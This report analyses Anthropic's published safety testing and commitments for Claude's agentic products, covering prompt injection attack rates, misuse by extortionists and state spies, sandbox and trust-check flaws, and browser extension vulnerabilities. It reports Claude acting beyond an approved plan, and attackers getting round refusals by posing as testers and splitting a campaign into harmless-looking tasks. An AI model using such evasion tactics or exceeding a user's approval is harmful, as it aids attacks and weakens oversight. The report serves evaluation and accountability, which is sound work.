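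The caption under the table still describes the old result, in which the instruction reduced cheating "by over 9×" for Opus 4 and 4.5 times for Sonnet 4, and suggests that Opus 4 may be easier to steer. The corrected reductions are about 2.7 times for Opus 4 and 7.3 times for Sonnet 4, which suggests that Sonnet 4 may be easier to steer instead. Someone who reads the caption but not the footnote will draw the wrong conclusion.

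Even so, a reader can see what changed and when. Anthropic's security page for Claude Code and its help page for the browser extension have no such log. Change logs have also appeared in later system cards. In the log for Opus 4.5, Anthropic admitted that it had misreported which puzzles it used to train the model for a reasoning benchmark.

### The system cards of 2026

By 2026, agentic safety had become a standard part of the system cards. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has the same main tests as the one for Opus 4.5. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 no longer lists the old test of malicious coding requests, but it adds a test of influence campaigns run by agents and a live bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws. The card for Claude Opus 5, from July, again covers misuse of coding and computer use agents, influence operations and prompt injection.

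Opus 4.6 resisted attacks better than Opus 4.5 in coding but worse in computer use. A Superalign article that reproduces Shade results for Opus 4.6 gives a success rate of 0% for attacks on coding, even after 200 attempts. For computer use, it gives 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200, or 57.1% after 200 with safeguards. Opus 4.5 had done much better on computer use in both thinking modes. The percentages after 200 attempts again fit 14 scenarios (11 successes without safeguards and eight with them), so the exact rates are uncertain, but a rise from at most four successes for Opus 4.5 to 11 is hard to put down to chance.

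The Decoder reported that the success rate of prompt injection attacks in a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. These figures can't be compared with the 33.6% for Opus 4.5 after ten attempts, because the number of attempts is different and The Decoder's name for the newer benchmark suggests that it covers only indirect attacks, in which the hostile text comes from a third party.

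VentureBeat's comparison of what AI developers publish named Anthropic's outside testers as Gray Swan, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Apollo Research. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, however, UK AISI and Apollo helped assess the model's general behaviour, while Gray Swan tested prompt injection. Anthropic also uses Gray Swan's software for the adaptive attacks. VentureBeat argued for publishing results over repeated attempts and noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 included none. An outside test of that model found that jailbreak success rose from 4.3% to 78.5% over longer conversations.

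### Which results can be compared

Few of these tests stayed the same for long. The main ones, apart from the browser tests, are:

| Test | Cards | Comparison between cards |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed prompt injection set | February and May 2025 | Doubtful, because it grew from 176 tasks to about 600 |
| MCP, computer use and tool use sets | September 2025 | Not with the earlier mixed set or with Shade |
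| Gray Swan benchmark | From September 2025 | Only with the same attacks and number of attempts |
| Shade, coding and computer use | From November 2025 | Possible if the scenarios and thinking mode match |
| 150 prohibited coding requests | May, September and November 2025 | Possible for September and November; the May score is an average with two other sets |
| Malicious use of Claude Code | From September 2025 | Not between September and November |
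| Malicious computer use, 112 cases | From November 2025 | Only for large differences |
| Claude Code impossible tasks | May 2025 | Corrected figures only |

Sonnet 4 appears in more than one card, which gives an idea of how much the test matters. In the computer use tests, the success rate of attacks on it fell from 31% in May to 25.7% in September without safeguards, but rose from 14% to 17.4% with them. Because the model was the same, the differences must come from the tests, the safeguards or chance.

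Even on tests with the same name, a model's score can differ between cards. *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, an article about the Opus 4.6 card, gives refusal rates of 86.08% for Sonnet 4.5 and 77.68% for Haiku 4.5 on malicious computer use tasks. Their scores in the Opus 4.5 card were about three and five points lower, respectively. A gap of that size between models in different cards could therefore come entirely from the retest.

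As with the browser tests, comparisons within one table are the safest, although an adaptive attacker will not send each model identical text.

### What a model card can show about a product

A system card can show how a model behaves without added safeguards. This is useful to know for every product built on the model, because a safeguard may fail or a developer may leave it out. Testing without safeguards is also the fairest way to compare two models. The Shade results give programmers a good reason to prefer Opus 4.5 to Sonnet 4.5 for reading untrusted code, whatever software they use.

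A card can also include tests of part of a product. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude the tools, system prompt and file reminders from Claude Code, and in that set-up Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.31% of covert requests. If another company builds its own coding agent on Sonnet 4.5 and copies the tools but not the instructions, the card's other figure, 52.42%, is a better guide to its product, unless the company writes equally good instructions of its own. Readers need to know which safeguards the company uses to choose between the two figures.

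For Claude Code, the cards leave out some of the most important protection. The test descriptions don't mention a person who reads permission prompts, and Anthropic ran the November coding attacks without additional safeguards. The operating-system sandbox could have stopped some of the successful attacks from sending data to an unknown address, though not from making harmful edits inside the project. The attack rates in the card may overstate the risk to a careful user with the sandbox on, but there is no measurement of by how much.

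The tests can also understate the risk. Testing each product separately can miss an attack that starts on a web page in Claude for Chrome and continues in Claude Code through the connection between them. Users may choose an older model than the one in the latest card. An attack rate also goes out of date when the product's safeguards change, as Anthropic's browser tests showed in November 2025.

The software around a model also matters for catastrophic risks. Opus 4.5's benchmark scores had roughly reached the level at which Anthropic could no longer easily rule out that the model's autonomy required ASL-4 safeguards, so Anthropic also relied on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily in Claude Code. None thought it could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, which was the threshold. But Anthropic considered it plausible that models with highly effective scaffolding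 were not far from that threshold, so a better version of Claude Code could weaken the conclusion without any change to the model.

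## What came to light after release?

Within days of the computer use launch in October 2024, researchers showed that content on a web page could take control of the agent, as Anthropic had warned developers it might. Anthropic gave less warning of later events in its documents. In the most serious incidents it disclosed in 2025, a criminal and a group of spies used Claude Code to attack others, but the product's security pages were mainly about protecting its users.

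### Extortion with Claude Code

In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and then demanded money not to publish it. The operation, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-2002, potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Anthropic put the demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in one passage but wrote in another that they occasionally exceeded $500,000.

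Claude Code searched for vulnerable systems, helped the criminal break into networks, wrote malware and sorted the stolen records. It also analysed victims' finances to suggest ransom amounts and drafted a threatening note for each victim. According to Anthropic, Claude Code made strategic decisions as well as tactical ones, such as which data to take. Anthropic wrote a few months later that humans had still been "very much in the loop" in this case. Anthropic didn't report how many victims paid, and the sample documents it published are simulations, so outsiders can't judge how good Claude Code's work was.

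Anthropic banned the accounts, shared technical indicators with partners, and began developing a classifier for this kind of activity and a second detection method. Claude Code's permission prompts did not stop the attacker, because they protect the user from the agent and the attacker was the user.

Anthropic had measured part of this risk in its May 2025 system card, but most of the harmful requests in that test were clearly prohibited, while the criminal claimed to be an authorised security tester. Anthropic added disguised requests to its tests in September, a month after publishing this case.

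Another case from the August report weakens the October 2024 addendum's argument about novice hackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), the post announcing the report, described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware made with AI. Selling ransomware is less serious than the catastrophes the addendum considered, but the criminal had evidently got much of the knowledge they lacked from the model.

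### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a larger operation. It attributed the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, and published the details two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Some coverage exaggerated that number. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened by saying that Anthropic had claimed at least 30 breaches.

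Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to an actual break-in. In a shorter post under the same title, Anthropic put this at perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. The full report contains two examples of how the work was divided:

| Stage | Claude's working time | Human working time |
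|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

Anthropic based the 80–90% figure on the pace, number and pattern of requests but didn't define a unit of work. The figure also seems to leave out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people had built the software framework that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. He estimated that without Claude, the campaign would have taken a team of about ten. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so the attackers had to check its results.

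The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the shorter post and noted the change at the foot of the page. The original version said that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. Claude had actually made "thousands of requests, often multiple per second".

Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them over ten days, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on earlier detection. The attackers had posed as legitimate security testers, much as the extortionist had. That disguise evidently still helped after the measures Anthropic announced in August, although the sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

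The system cards reported whether Claude refused malicious coding requests, but the tests judged each request separately. The GTG-1002 attackers gave Claude tasks that each looked legitimate, so a model that refused every malicious request in those tests might still have helped them. To measure this risk, Anthropic would have to test whether Claude and the systems monitoring it can recognise a harmful campaign across many sessions.

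### What critics said was missing

The most common complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Toby Murray, a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, explained in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) that without these indicators, defenders couldn't tell whether the same campaign had hit them too.

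Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, added that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things" that existing tools could detect. Anthropic largely agreed about the techniques, since it had reported that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, but it considered the automation new. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated and how reliable its output had been. She asked for prompts, code samples and examples of failures.

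BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported that some researchers and AI practitioners called Anthropic's report "made up" or accused the company of overstating the incident. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the missing indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with whom it had information-sharing agreements, so their absence from the report isn't good evidence that it invented the campaign. But this doesn't help a chemical company that didn't receive them, and the public still can't check the 80–90% estimate, the report's most striking claim.

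The attribution to China is also hard to check. Klein pointed to overlaps in infrastructure and behaviour with known Chinese groups, the choice of targets, activity during regular office hours and a pause that coincided with a Chinese holiday. He said there was other evidence he couldn't reveal. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state-backed group would use an American company's closely monitored model and suggested the group may have wanted to be noticed.

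Misuse reports like these are a separate form of disclosure, which Anthropic writes after it has found harm. They show what determined people do with a product, which testing before release can only approximate. They cover only the misuse that Anthropic detects and chooses to publish, so nobody can calculate a misuse rate from the 17 organisations in one case or the 30 in the other. They also take time to publish. Anthropic later dated its extortion findings to June 2025, which means customers waited about two months to learn of each case. Anthropic published another such report, *Countering misuse of AI*, in September 2026.

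### Independent tests of computer use

Outside researchers provided some of the attack rates missing from the launch documents. *RedTeamCUA* (2025) tested agents in an environment that combined websites with a desktop operating system, and ran each attack three times. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition to attack agents from several developers. Saban tried hand-written versions of published attacks on newer models in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026).

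| Test | Model | Attack success rate | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RedTeamCUA* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 20.17% (11.76%) | At least two of three runs (all three) |
| *RedTeamCUA* | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 32.49% (21.58%) | At least two of three runs (all three) |
| Public competition | Claude Opus 4.5, computer use | 1.1% | Successful attacks as a share of all chats |
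| Saban | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 0 of 140 | Multi-step attack in a browser |

The first row is the most useful for judging the October 2024 documents. Seven months after the launch, outsiders had a figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was high enough to matter to any developer deciding whether to let the agent browse unsupervised.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it is possible to make a rough comparison with Anthropic's own test. At least as many attacks must have succeeded once as succeeded twice, so the average success rate of a single run was at least

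(32.49 + 32.49 + 21.58) / 3 ≈ 28.9%.

The outside result in *RedTeamCUA* is close to the 26% that Anthropic measured without safeguards in February 2025, which suggests that Anthropic's test wasn't unusually easy. However, the two tests used different attacks and tasks, and the results in *RedTeamCUA* ranged from 0% to 52% across nine categories, so a different mix of attacks could have changed its average considerably.

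The software around the model also affected how often attacks succeeded. When the researchers ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a general language model adapted to the task, 30.46% of attacks succeeded in at least two runs, compared with 20.17% when they ran it as a specialised computer use agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly more vulnerable as a specialised agent, at 32.49% compared with 28.30%.

A newer agent can look more vulnerable partly because it is better at finishing what an attacker asks for. *VPI-Bench* (2025), a test of attacks that appear on the screen, therefore records attempted and completed attacks separately. It found that UI-TARS, a model trained to operate computers, was open to the attacks but not capable enough to carry out the malicious tasks. It also tested Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet with full access to a local machine, including its files and command line. This set-up is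 closer to a careless developer's than to the isolated one Anthropic had recommended.

The competition's attack success rate for Opus 4.5 was far lower, at 1.1%, but the counting method reduced it. The denominator includes chats in which the participant never submitted an attack for judging. An attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its visible reply met certain conditions, such as concealing the attack from the user. Anthropic's November 2025 computer use tests gave a similar range for this model, from 0% to 0.71% for a single attempt. The competition had an advantage over most internal tests because large numbers of people can think of attacks that a company's own testers overlook.

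Saban's finding that none of 140 attempts succeeded needs the most caution. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is 2.60%, but the attempts were split between two developers' models, so the limit for Claude alone is higher. More importantly, Anthropic's own red-teamers had far more success against the same Claude model. According to the Opus 4.8 system card, at least one in eight of their browser attacks succeeded even with safeguards on, so a test by outsiders isn't necessarily harder than one by the developer.

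Saban's explanation fits this difference. He attributes the 42–98% success rates in earlier papers largely to attack text that researchers had optimised by machine, not to the general kinds of attack. He also notes that the highest figures tend to come from retired models. On a related benchmark for coding agents, the models that had resisted every multi-step browser attack fell to as many as 100% of attacks hidden in skills, which are packages of instructions that extend what an agent can do. He concludes that developers have concentrated their defences on browsers. Opus 4.6 had stopped every coding attack in Anthropic's own adaptive test, but one good coding result may not cover every way hostile text can reach an agent.

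### Security advisories for Claude Code

All these tests measure whether a model obeys hostile text. An agent's ordinary software can also contain flaws, which developers disclose in security advisories. Most of these flaws get a CVE number, which identifies them in an international catalogue, and many get a severity score from 0 to 10. A score of 7 or more is high, and 9 or more is critical.

stack.watch's *Anthropic Claude Code*, a list compiled from CVE records, shows 12 entries for 2025 and 17 for 2026 up to June, although a few of the later ones are for Anthropic's desktop app. The table shows some of the main flaws, with scores from CVELogic, another list of published flaws, where it gives one.

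| Published | Safeguard or part affected | Severity | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2025 | Extensions for code editors | High | 1.0.24 (VS Code) |
| 5 August 2025 | Folder limit | High | 0.2.111 |
| 5 August 2025 | Approval prompt | High | 1.0.20 |
| 16 August 2025 | Approval before sending out file contents | High | 1.0.4 |
| 10 September 2025 | Approval prompt and trust check (two flaws) | 8.7 each | 1.0.105 |
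| 3 October 2025 | Trust check | 8.7 | 1.0.111 |
| 21 November 2025 | Limits on writing files | 8.7 | 2.0.31 |
| 21 January 2026 | Trust check | 5.3 | 2.0.65 |
| 6 February 2026 | Sandbox | 7.7 | 2.1.2 |
| 20 March 2026 | Trust check | 7.7 | 2.1.53 |
| 21 April 2026 | Sandbox | 7.7 | 2.1.64 |
| 5 May 2026 | Trust check | 7.7 | 2.1.84 |

Severity ratings depend partly on the scoring method. OSV (2025), a database of flaws in open-source packages, rates the August flaw in the folder limit as high, while GitLab scores it 9.1, which is critical. CVELogic lists 20 flaws from September 2025 to May 2026, of which 16 score as high and none as critical.

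Many of the flaws were in safeguards that Anthropic told users to rely on in its documentation. Seven of those 20 let a hostile project bypass the trust check for new folders. Anthropic's warning that no system is immune to attack is too general to alert a developer that a particular prompt may fail to appear. The sandbox flaws also undercut Anthropic's October 2025 claim that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". GitLab lists another way out of the sandbox in a later advisory.

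One problem was the wording of the trust check. In an advisory that Fluid Attacks (2025) dates to 3 September, Anthropic acknowledged that the question "did not properly document" that answering yes would let Claude Code execute files in the folder without asking again. Until Anthropic rewrote the warning, even a careful reader could have misunderstood what they were agreeing to.

Anthropic usually fixed a flaw well before disclosing it. For example, it fixed a flaw disclosed in December 2025 in version 1.0.93, and a later version was already available by 10 September. Most users received fixes automatically, and a delay gives the others time to update before attackers learn of the problem. The delay also makes an advisory of little help in deciding whether to use the current version.

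The number of advisories isn't a good measure of how unsafe Claude Code is, because a company that rewards outsiders for finding flaws will have more to publish. *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities* lists 34 CVE records since 2025. None is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws, although three have public attack code. To exploit many of the flaws, an attacker would also have needed to get Claude to read hostile text, so better resistance to prompt injection would have reduced the danger.

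These records are easy to miss. Under known incidents and vulnerabilities for Claude Code, the AI Agent Index lists only the espionage campaign.

### Flaws in the Chrome extension

Researchers found similar problems in the browser extension. The Hacker News (2026) reported in March that Koi Security had discovered a flaw, ShadowPrompt, that let any website send instructions to Claude as though the user had written them. The user only had to visit the page. BeyondMachines reports that every version before 1.0.41, released on 15 January 2026, was vulnerable. The flaw was therefore present when Anthropic opened the extension to all paying subscribers in December 2025.

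| Flaw | Severity | Disclosure and fix |
|---|---|---|
| ShadowPrompt, found by Koi Security | 7.5 | Fixed on 15 January 2026, public in March |
| ClaudeBleed, found by LayerX | No score found | Reported to Anthropic on 27 April 2026, update on 6 May |
| Two flaws found by Manifold Security | 7.7 for one of them, or 9.6 with automatic execution | Reported on 21 May 2026, unpatched in the version of 7 July |

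The ShadowPrompt score comes from Tech Jacks Solutions' *ShadowPrompt* (2026). VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw lets malicious add-ons hijack AI actions* reports that the attacker in ClaudeBleed was another browser extension, whose commands Claude's extension wrongly treated as messages from a trusted page. TechRadar reported Manifold Security's claim that the last two flaws remained unpatched. The researchers said Anthropic had acknowledged their report within a day.

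Anthropic's published attack rates for the extension don't cover flaws like these, in which the instruction appeared to come from the user or a built-in workflow rather than from web content. A model that resists every injection on a page could still follow such an instruction. Anthropic had warned users in general terms that attacks were possible, and its safety documents dealt mainly with the model's behaviour, not mistakes in the extension's own code.

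The higher score for automatic execution also shows how much a confirmation step can limit the damage. This matters more now that the extension's Cowork side panel skips most confirmations by default.

After the December 2025 release, the security company Zenity examined how the extension was built. In *Claude in Chrome*, Zenity Labs' researchers pointed out that the agent always has access to the user's logged-in accounts and can run code on web pages and read developer information such as network requests, which they warned could expose login tokens. The exposure may be narrower than they suggest, because the tool for reading requests leaves out message headers and contents, where many such secrets are found, but some websites do put secrets in web addresses.

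Zenity Labs also tested "Ask before acting", the mode in which Claude proposes a plan for the user to approve. The testers asked for a summary of a page and approved a simple plan, but Claude also visited Wikipedia, which the plan hadn't mentioned. The extra visit was harmless, and a single example doesn't show how often this happens. But Anthropic had called permissions its first line of defence, and it had published no figure for how often Claude goes beyond an approved plan. Zenity Labs gave no attack success rates either, so its analysis shows where the extension might fail but not how likely failure is.

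## What had Anthropic committed to publish?

Anthropic's written commitments mostly covered models, not products. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required it to publish model cards and summaries of risk assessments, and it agreed in the 2023 White House commitments to report on significant new models. The 2024 Seoul commitments also cover AI "systems", which could include a browser agent, but they don't prescribe a particular document. None of these texts required a system card for a new feature on an existing model.

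Both outside pledges predate computer use. The RSP changed between releases:

| Release | RSP edition in force | New models launched with it |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use, 22 October 2024 | 15 October 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Claude Code preview, 24 February 2025 | 15 October 2024 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Claude Code general release, 22 May 2025 | Version 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
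| Claude for Chrome preview, 26 August 2025 | Version 2.2, 14 May 2025 | None |

### Publication under the RSP

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect a week before the computer use launch, committed the company to releasing "key information related to the evaluation and deployment of our models", without sensitive details. When it deployed a model, Anthropic would publish summaries of two internal documents. In a Capability Report, it argues that a model is far enough from certain dangerous abilities to stay under its current safeguards. In a Safeguards Report, it documents the stronger protections that a more dangerous model needs. Anthropic also promised to publish its plans for future assessments and, from time to time, information on internal reports of possible non-compliance.

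In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic committed to publish model cards for "significant new models", describing their capabilities, limitations, evaluations and intended uses. The commitment was part of the ASL-2 standard, which applied to all of Anthropic's models at the time. Anthropic did not define "significant", so it decided for itself whether an upgrade needed a card. Where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying it out) decides what it means, and Anthropic aims to clarify the point in the next edition.

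Under the policy, Anthropic assesses and reports on risk model by model. It compares one model with another to decide how much testing to do, writes a Capability Report about a model, and publishes a summary when it deploys the model. The policy treats deployment mainly as the time to publish and as the setting that safeguards have to protect. For a model that needs ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic also has to test whether people could misuse the deployed system, including on partners' platforms. That testing only has to cover catastrophic harm. The policy sets very few requirements for products themselves. One is that users must have a clearly marked way to report harmful outputs from within the product.

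The RSP covers only catastrophic risks, so it doesn't address ordinary prompt injection. For fraud and other abuse, Anthropic refers readers to its Usage Policy. The RSP's entry on cyber operations is closer to the misuse of Claude Code, since it mentions models that could orchestrate "extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions". Anthropic had not set a threshold for this ability. It promised to run tests before or after deployment and to record notable results alongside its Capability Reports, and it hoped to publish updates about every six months.

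### What triggered a full assessment

Anthropic wrote a Capability Report after what it called a comprehensive assessment. To decide whether a model needed one, it first checked whether the model was "notably more capable" than the last model to go through the full process. Either of these conditions was enough:

- The model's results on automated tests in risky domains had improved by at least as much as a fourfold increase in "Effective Compute" would predict. Effective Compute takes account of better algorithms as well as raw computing power, so a developer could reach this level with less than four times the hardware.
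- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer could also call for a comprehensive assessment at their own discretion. Otherwise, no further testing was necessary.

A footnote to the six-month condition lists agent scaffolding among the improvements that count. Claude Code is a scaffold, so the policy took account of this kind of software. But Anthropic had no way to measure how much such improvements added, so it counted calendar time instead. Unless the Responsible Scaling Officer intervened, launching a new agentic feature could not trigger an assessment by itself, however much it increased what a model could do.

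When Anthropic ran a comprehensive assessment, it had to consider what realistic attackers could achieve with scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting, and at minimum give the model some basic training in using tools. It also had to map the most likely and serious routes to catastrophe and argue that it had not overlooked a substantial one. Anthropic gave some preliminary reasoning of this kind about computer use in the October 2024 addendum.

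One can reasonably argue that Anthropic didn't need to repeat all this with every new feature. It had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold even if widely accessible techniques improved, and to forecast how much they might improve before the next round of tests. An assessment with a large enough safety margin would already cover a coding tool released a month later. The argument is weakest in its reliance on the forecast, which Anthropic called informal, admitting that estimating these future effects was "very difficult".

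### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

According to the October 2024 addendum, the models released with computer use did not trigger the full evaluation protocol. This implies that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's improvement was below the fourfold Effective Compute threshold.

The six-month condition is harder to check because it depends on which assessment the six months are counted from. Anthropic published the Claude 3 model card in March 2024, more than six months before the upgrade. If the assessment of that family was the last comprehensive one, the upgrade seems to have met the condition, which would be hard to reconcile with the addendum. But if Anthropic also comprehensively assessed the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the upgrade came about four months after that model's release in June and did not meet the condition. These intervals are based on publication dates, which only roughly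 indicate when testing finished.

Until 15 October, the period was three months, short enough that either starting date would have required a full assessment. Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that the shorter period had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones and better methods. That reason is plausible, and nothing in the policy suggests that Anthropic made the change with computer use in mind. But the new period took effect seven days before a release that it may have affected.

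Anthropic still tested the upgraded model for catastrophic risks and described the results in the addendum, which reduced the practical loss. But without a comprehensive assessment, it had no new Capability Report to summarise. The commitments that still applied were its general promise to publish key information and its promise to publish model cards.

Anthropic kept the old name for the upgrade, which leaves some doubt about whether it was a "significant new model". US AISI (2024) called it "Sonnet 3.5 (new)" to distinguish it from the original. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* calls the two models it covers the "latest additions to the Claude family" and says it aims to provide comprehensive information about them. This suggests that Anthropic regarded both as new models and the addendum as sufficient documentation.

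Anthropic had set a precedent in June, when it published an addendum instead of a new model card for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though that model outperformed Claude 3 Opus, until then its most capable model. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* (2024) explains this choice by describing the model as "an evolution of the Claude 3 model family". On this reading, even a new best model would not need its own card if it belonged to an existing family. The RSP's wording allows this, since an addendum can contain everything the policy requires of a model card.

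### The 2025 editions

Anthropic revised the RSP twice in the spring of 2025. On 31 March, version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes and split the threshold for automated AI research into two levels. The ASL-3 security standard must guard against attempts by certain employees to steal a model, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which is version 2.2, defines that group more narrowly. The promises about disclosure and model cards, and the conditions for a comprehensive assessment, are the same as in October 2024.

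System cards accompanied the two Claude Code launches, but the RSP did not require them to cover Claude Code. Claude for Chrome came with no new model, so its launch did not call for a system card or a summary.

The small size of the Chrome pilot made no difference under these rules. In the RSP's footnote on limited deployments, Anthropic says that if it doesn't deploy a model publicly, it expects to share evaluation details with the US government instead. The footnote doesn't cover Claude for Chrome, because only the product was restricted and Anthropic already offered the underlying models to the public.

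### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, Anthropic and six other companies agreed to voluntary commitments negotiated with the US government. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists "transparency reports" among the main promises.

The introduction to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) describes a broad duty to make sure "products" are safe before release, which includes testing AI systems and publishing the results. The numbered commitments are narrower. In the sixth, the companies agreed to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". These reports should cover safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing.

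This promise applied to new model releases, so it did not cover Claude for Chrome, which was a new feature on an existing model. It could cover computer use and Claude Code only through the models launched alongside them.

Even a new model is in scope only if it is "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of models already released at the time. If "current" means July 2023, the bar is fixed at that level, and nearly every major model since then has probably cleared it. If it means the frontier at the time of each release, the commitment covers a model only when it is more powerful than everything else available, and a mid-sized model such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet might not qualify. The fixed bar is easier to apply and fits the purpose better, because users need to know a model's limits whether or not a competitor has a stronger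 one.

For models within scope, the companies also agreed to give significant attention in their red-teaming to "the effects of system interaction and tool use", and to disclose their red-teaming procedures in the reports. So the companies anticipated agents in 2023, but they committed to testing these effects only when releasing a new model. If a company adds tools to the same model a year later, the commitments don't require it to test or report again.

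The White House document says the companies intend the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. Anthropic still listed them among its voluntary commitments in August 2025, after a change of administration.

### The Seoul commitments

Anthropic was one of 16 companies that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit in Seoul. More companies joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that the companies affirmed a list of best practices, one of which was to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use".

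Because the text says "or", a company could argue that a report on the model is enough. A more natural reading is that the company should report on whatever it releases, which in August 2025 was a browser extension. The definition of frontier AI supports this reading, because it covers general-purpose "models or systems" that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. Claude for Chrome fits the definition fairly well if the model inside is advanced enough. Claude Code is a less obvious case because Anthropic built it for programming, though an agent with a command line can do many other things.

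If these products count as systems, Anthropic had promised to report publicly on their abilities, limits and proper uses. The commitment doesn't specify a format, level of detail or deadline, and it doesn't require attack success rates, so a blog post or help page could satisfy it.

The companies also agreed to assess risks before deploying a model or system, considering the deployment context and how well the safeguards work. An agentic feature changes both, so the Seoul text fits the three releases better than the RSP does on this point. The commitment to publish is weaker. In AGORA's copy, the companies promise "public transparency" on how they carry out the commitments, except where information would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details. The UK government's press release described this as transparency about the companies' "approaches" to safety. A company can explain its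 approach once in a general policy without publishing anything about a particular product.

The commitments mainly concern severe risks. Each company had to publish a safety framework on these risks by the next summit, in France, and say at what point they would become intolerable. Prompt injection against an individual user would rarely be that serious, so the list of best practices is more relevant to it than the promises about thresholds.

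### The framework for trustworthy agents

In August 2025, the month Claude for Chrome launched, Anthropic published *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*. It sets out five principles specifically for agents: keeping people in control, making agents' behaviour transparent, aligning agents with human values and expectations, protecting privacy, and securing agents' interactions with other systems.

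In the framework, "transparency" means that users can see what an agent is doing while it works. Anthropic's example is the to-do list in Claude Code, which shows the planned steps so that the user can question or change them. This helps during a task, but it doesn't help someone decide beforehand whether the product is safe enough to install. The framework doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing a risk assessment, test results or a system card for an agent.

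The wording is also cautious. Anthropic "aims" to follow the principles and "strives" to deal quickly with new vulnerabilities, which leaves open whether it will tell users about them. It mentions guidance for organisations on reducing risks and plans to revise the framework as its understanding improves. In its 2026 follow-up, *Trustworthy agents*, Anthropic said it expected both prompt injection and agents' misreading of users' intentions to become greater risks as agents gained abilities and took on more important work.

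### What Anthropic did without a written duty

Anthropic's usual practice went further than these texts required. In a version of its Transparency Hub dated two days after the Chrome launch, Anthropic wrote that it publishes a model card, system card or addendum "with each new model family release". It said the cards include known limitations, potential risks and the results of safety tests. This described Anthropic's practice and still tied the cards to models.

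The cards themselves had also grown beyond the RSP, which did not require the prompt injection tests in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*.

Anthropic promised to update the public version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) before any change took effect and to record the differences in a changelog. Including prompt injection tests in system cards was a practice rather than a commitment, so Anthropic could drop them from the next card without telling anyone.

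On the Hub, Anthropic listed system cards under the heading "Public Report on AI Systems", together with the RSP, its research, its Usage Policy and user guides. It linked the whole list to several pledges, including the Seoul commitments. Anthropic thus counted developer guides and other user instructions as helping to meet those commitments. This is defensible, since the commitments call for public reporting and don't specify a system card, but it allows instructions for using a product to count as reporting on its risks.

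In a passage about elections on the same Hub, Anthropic repeated its October 2024 judgement that computer use did not add to existing risks. It still stated this in the present tense, although it had released several stronger models since then.

### RSP version 3.0

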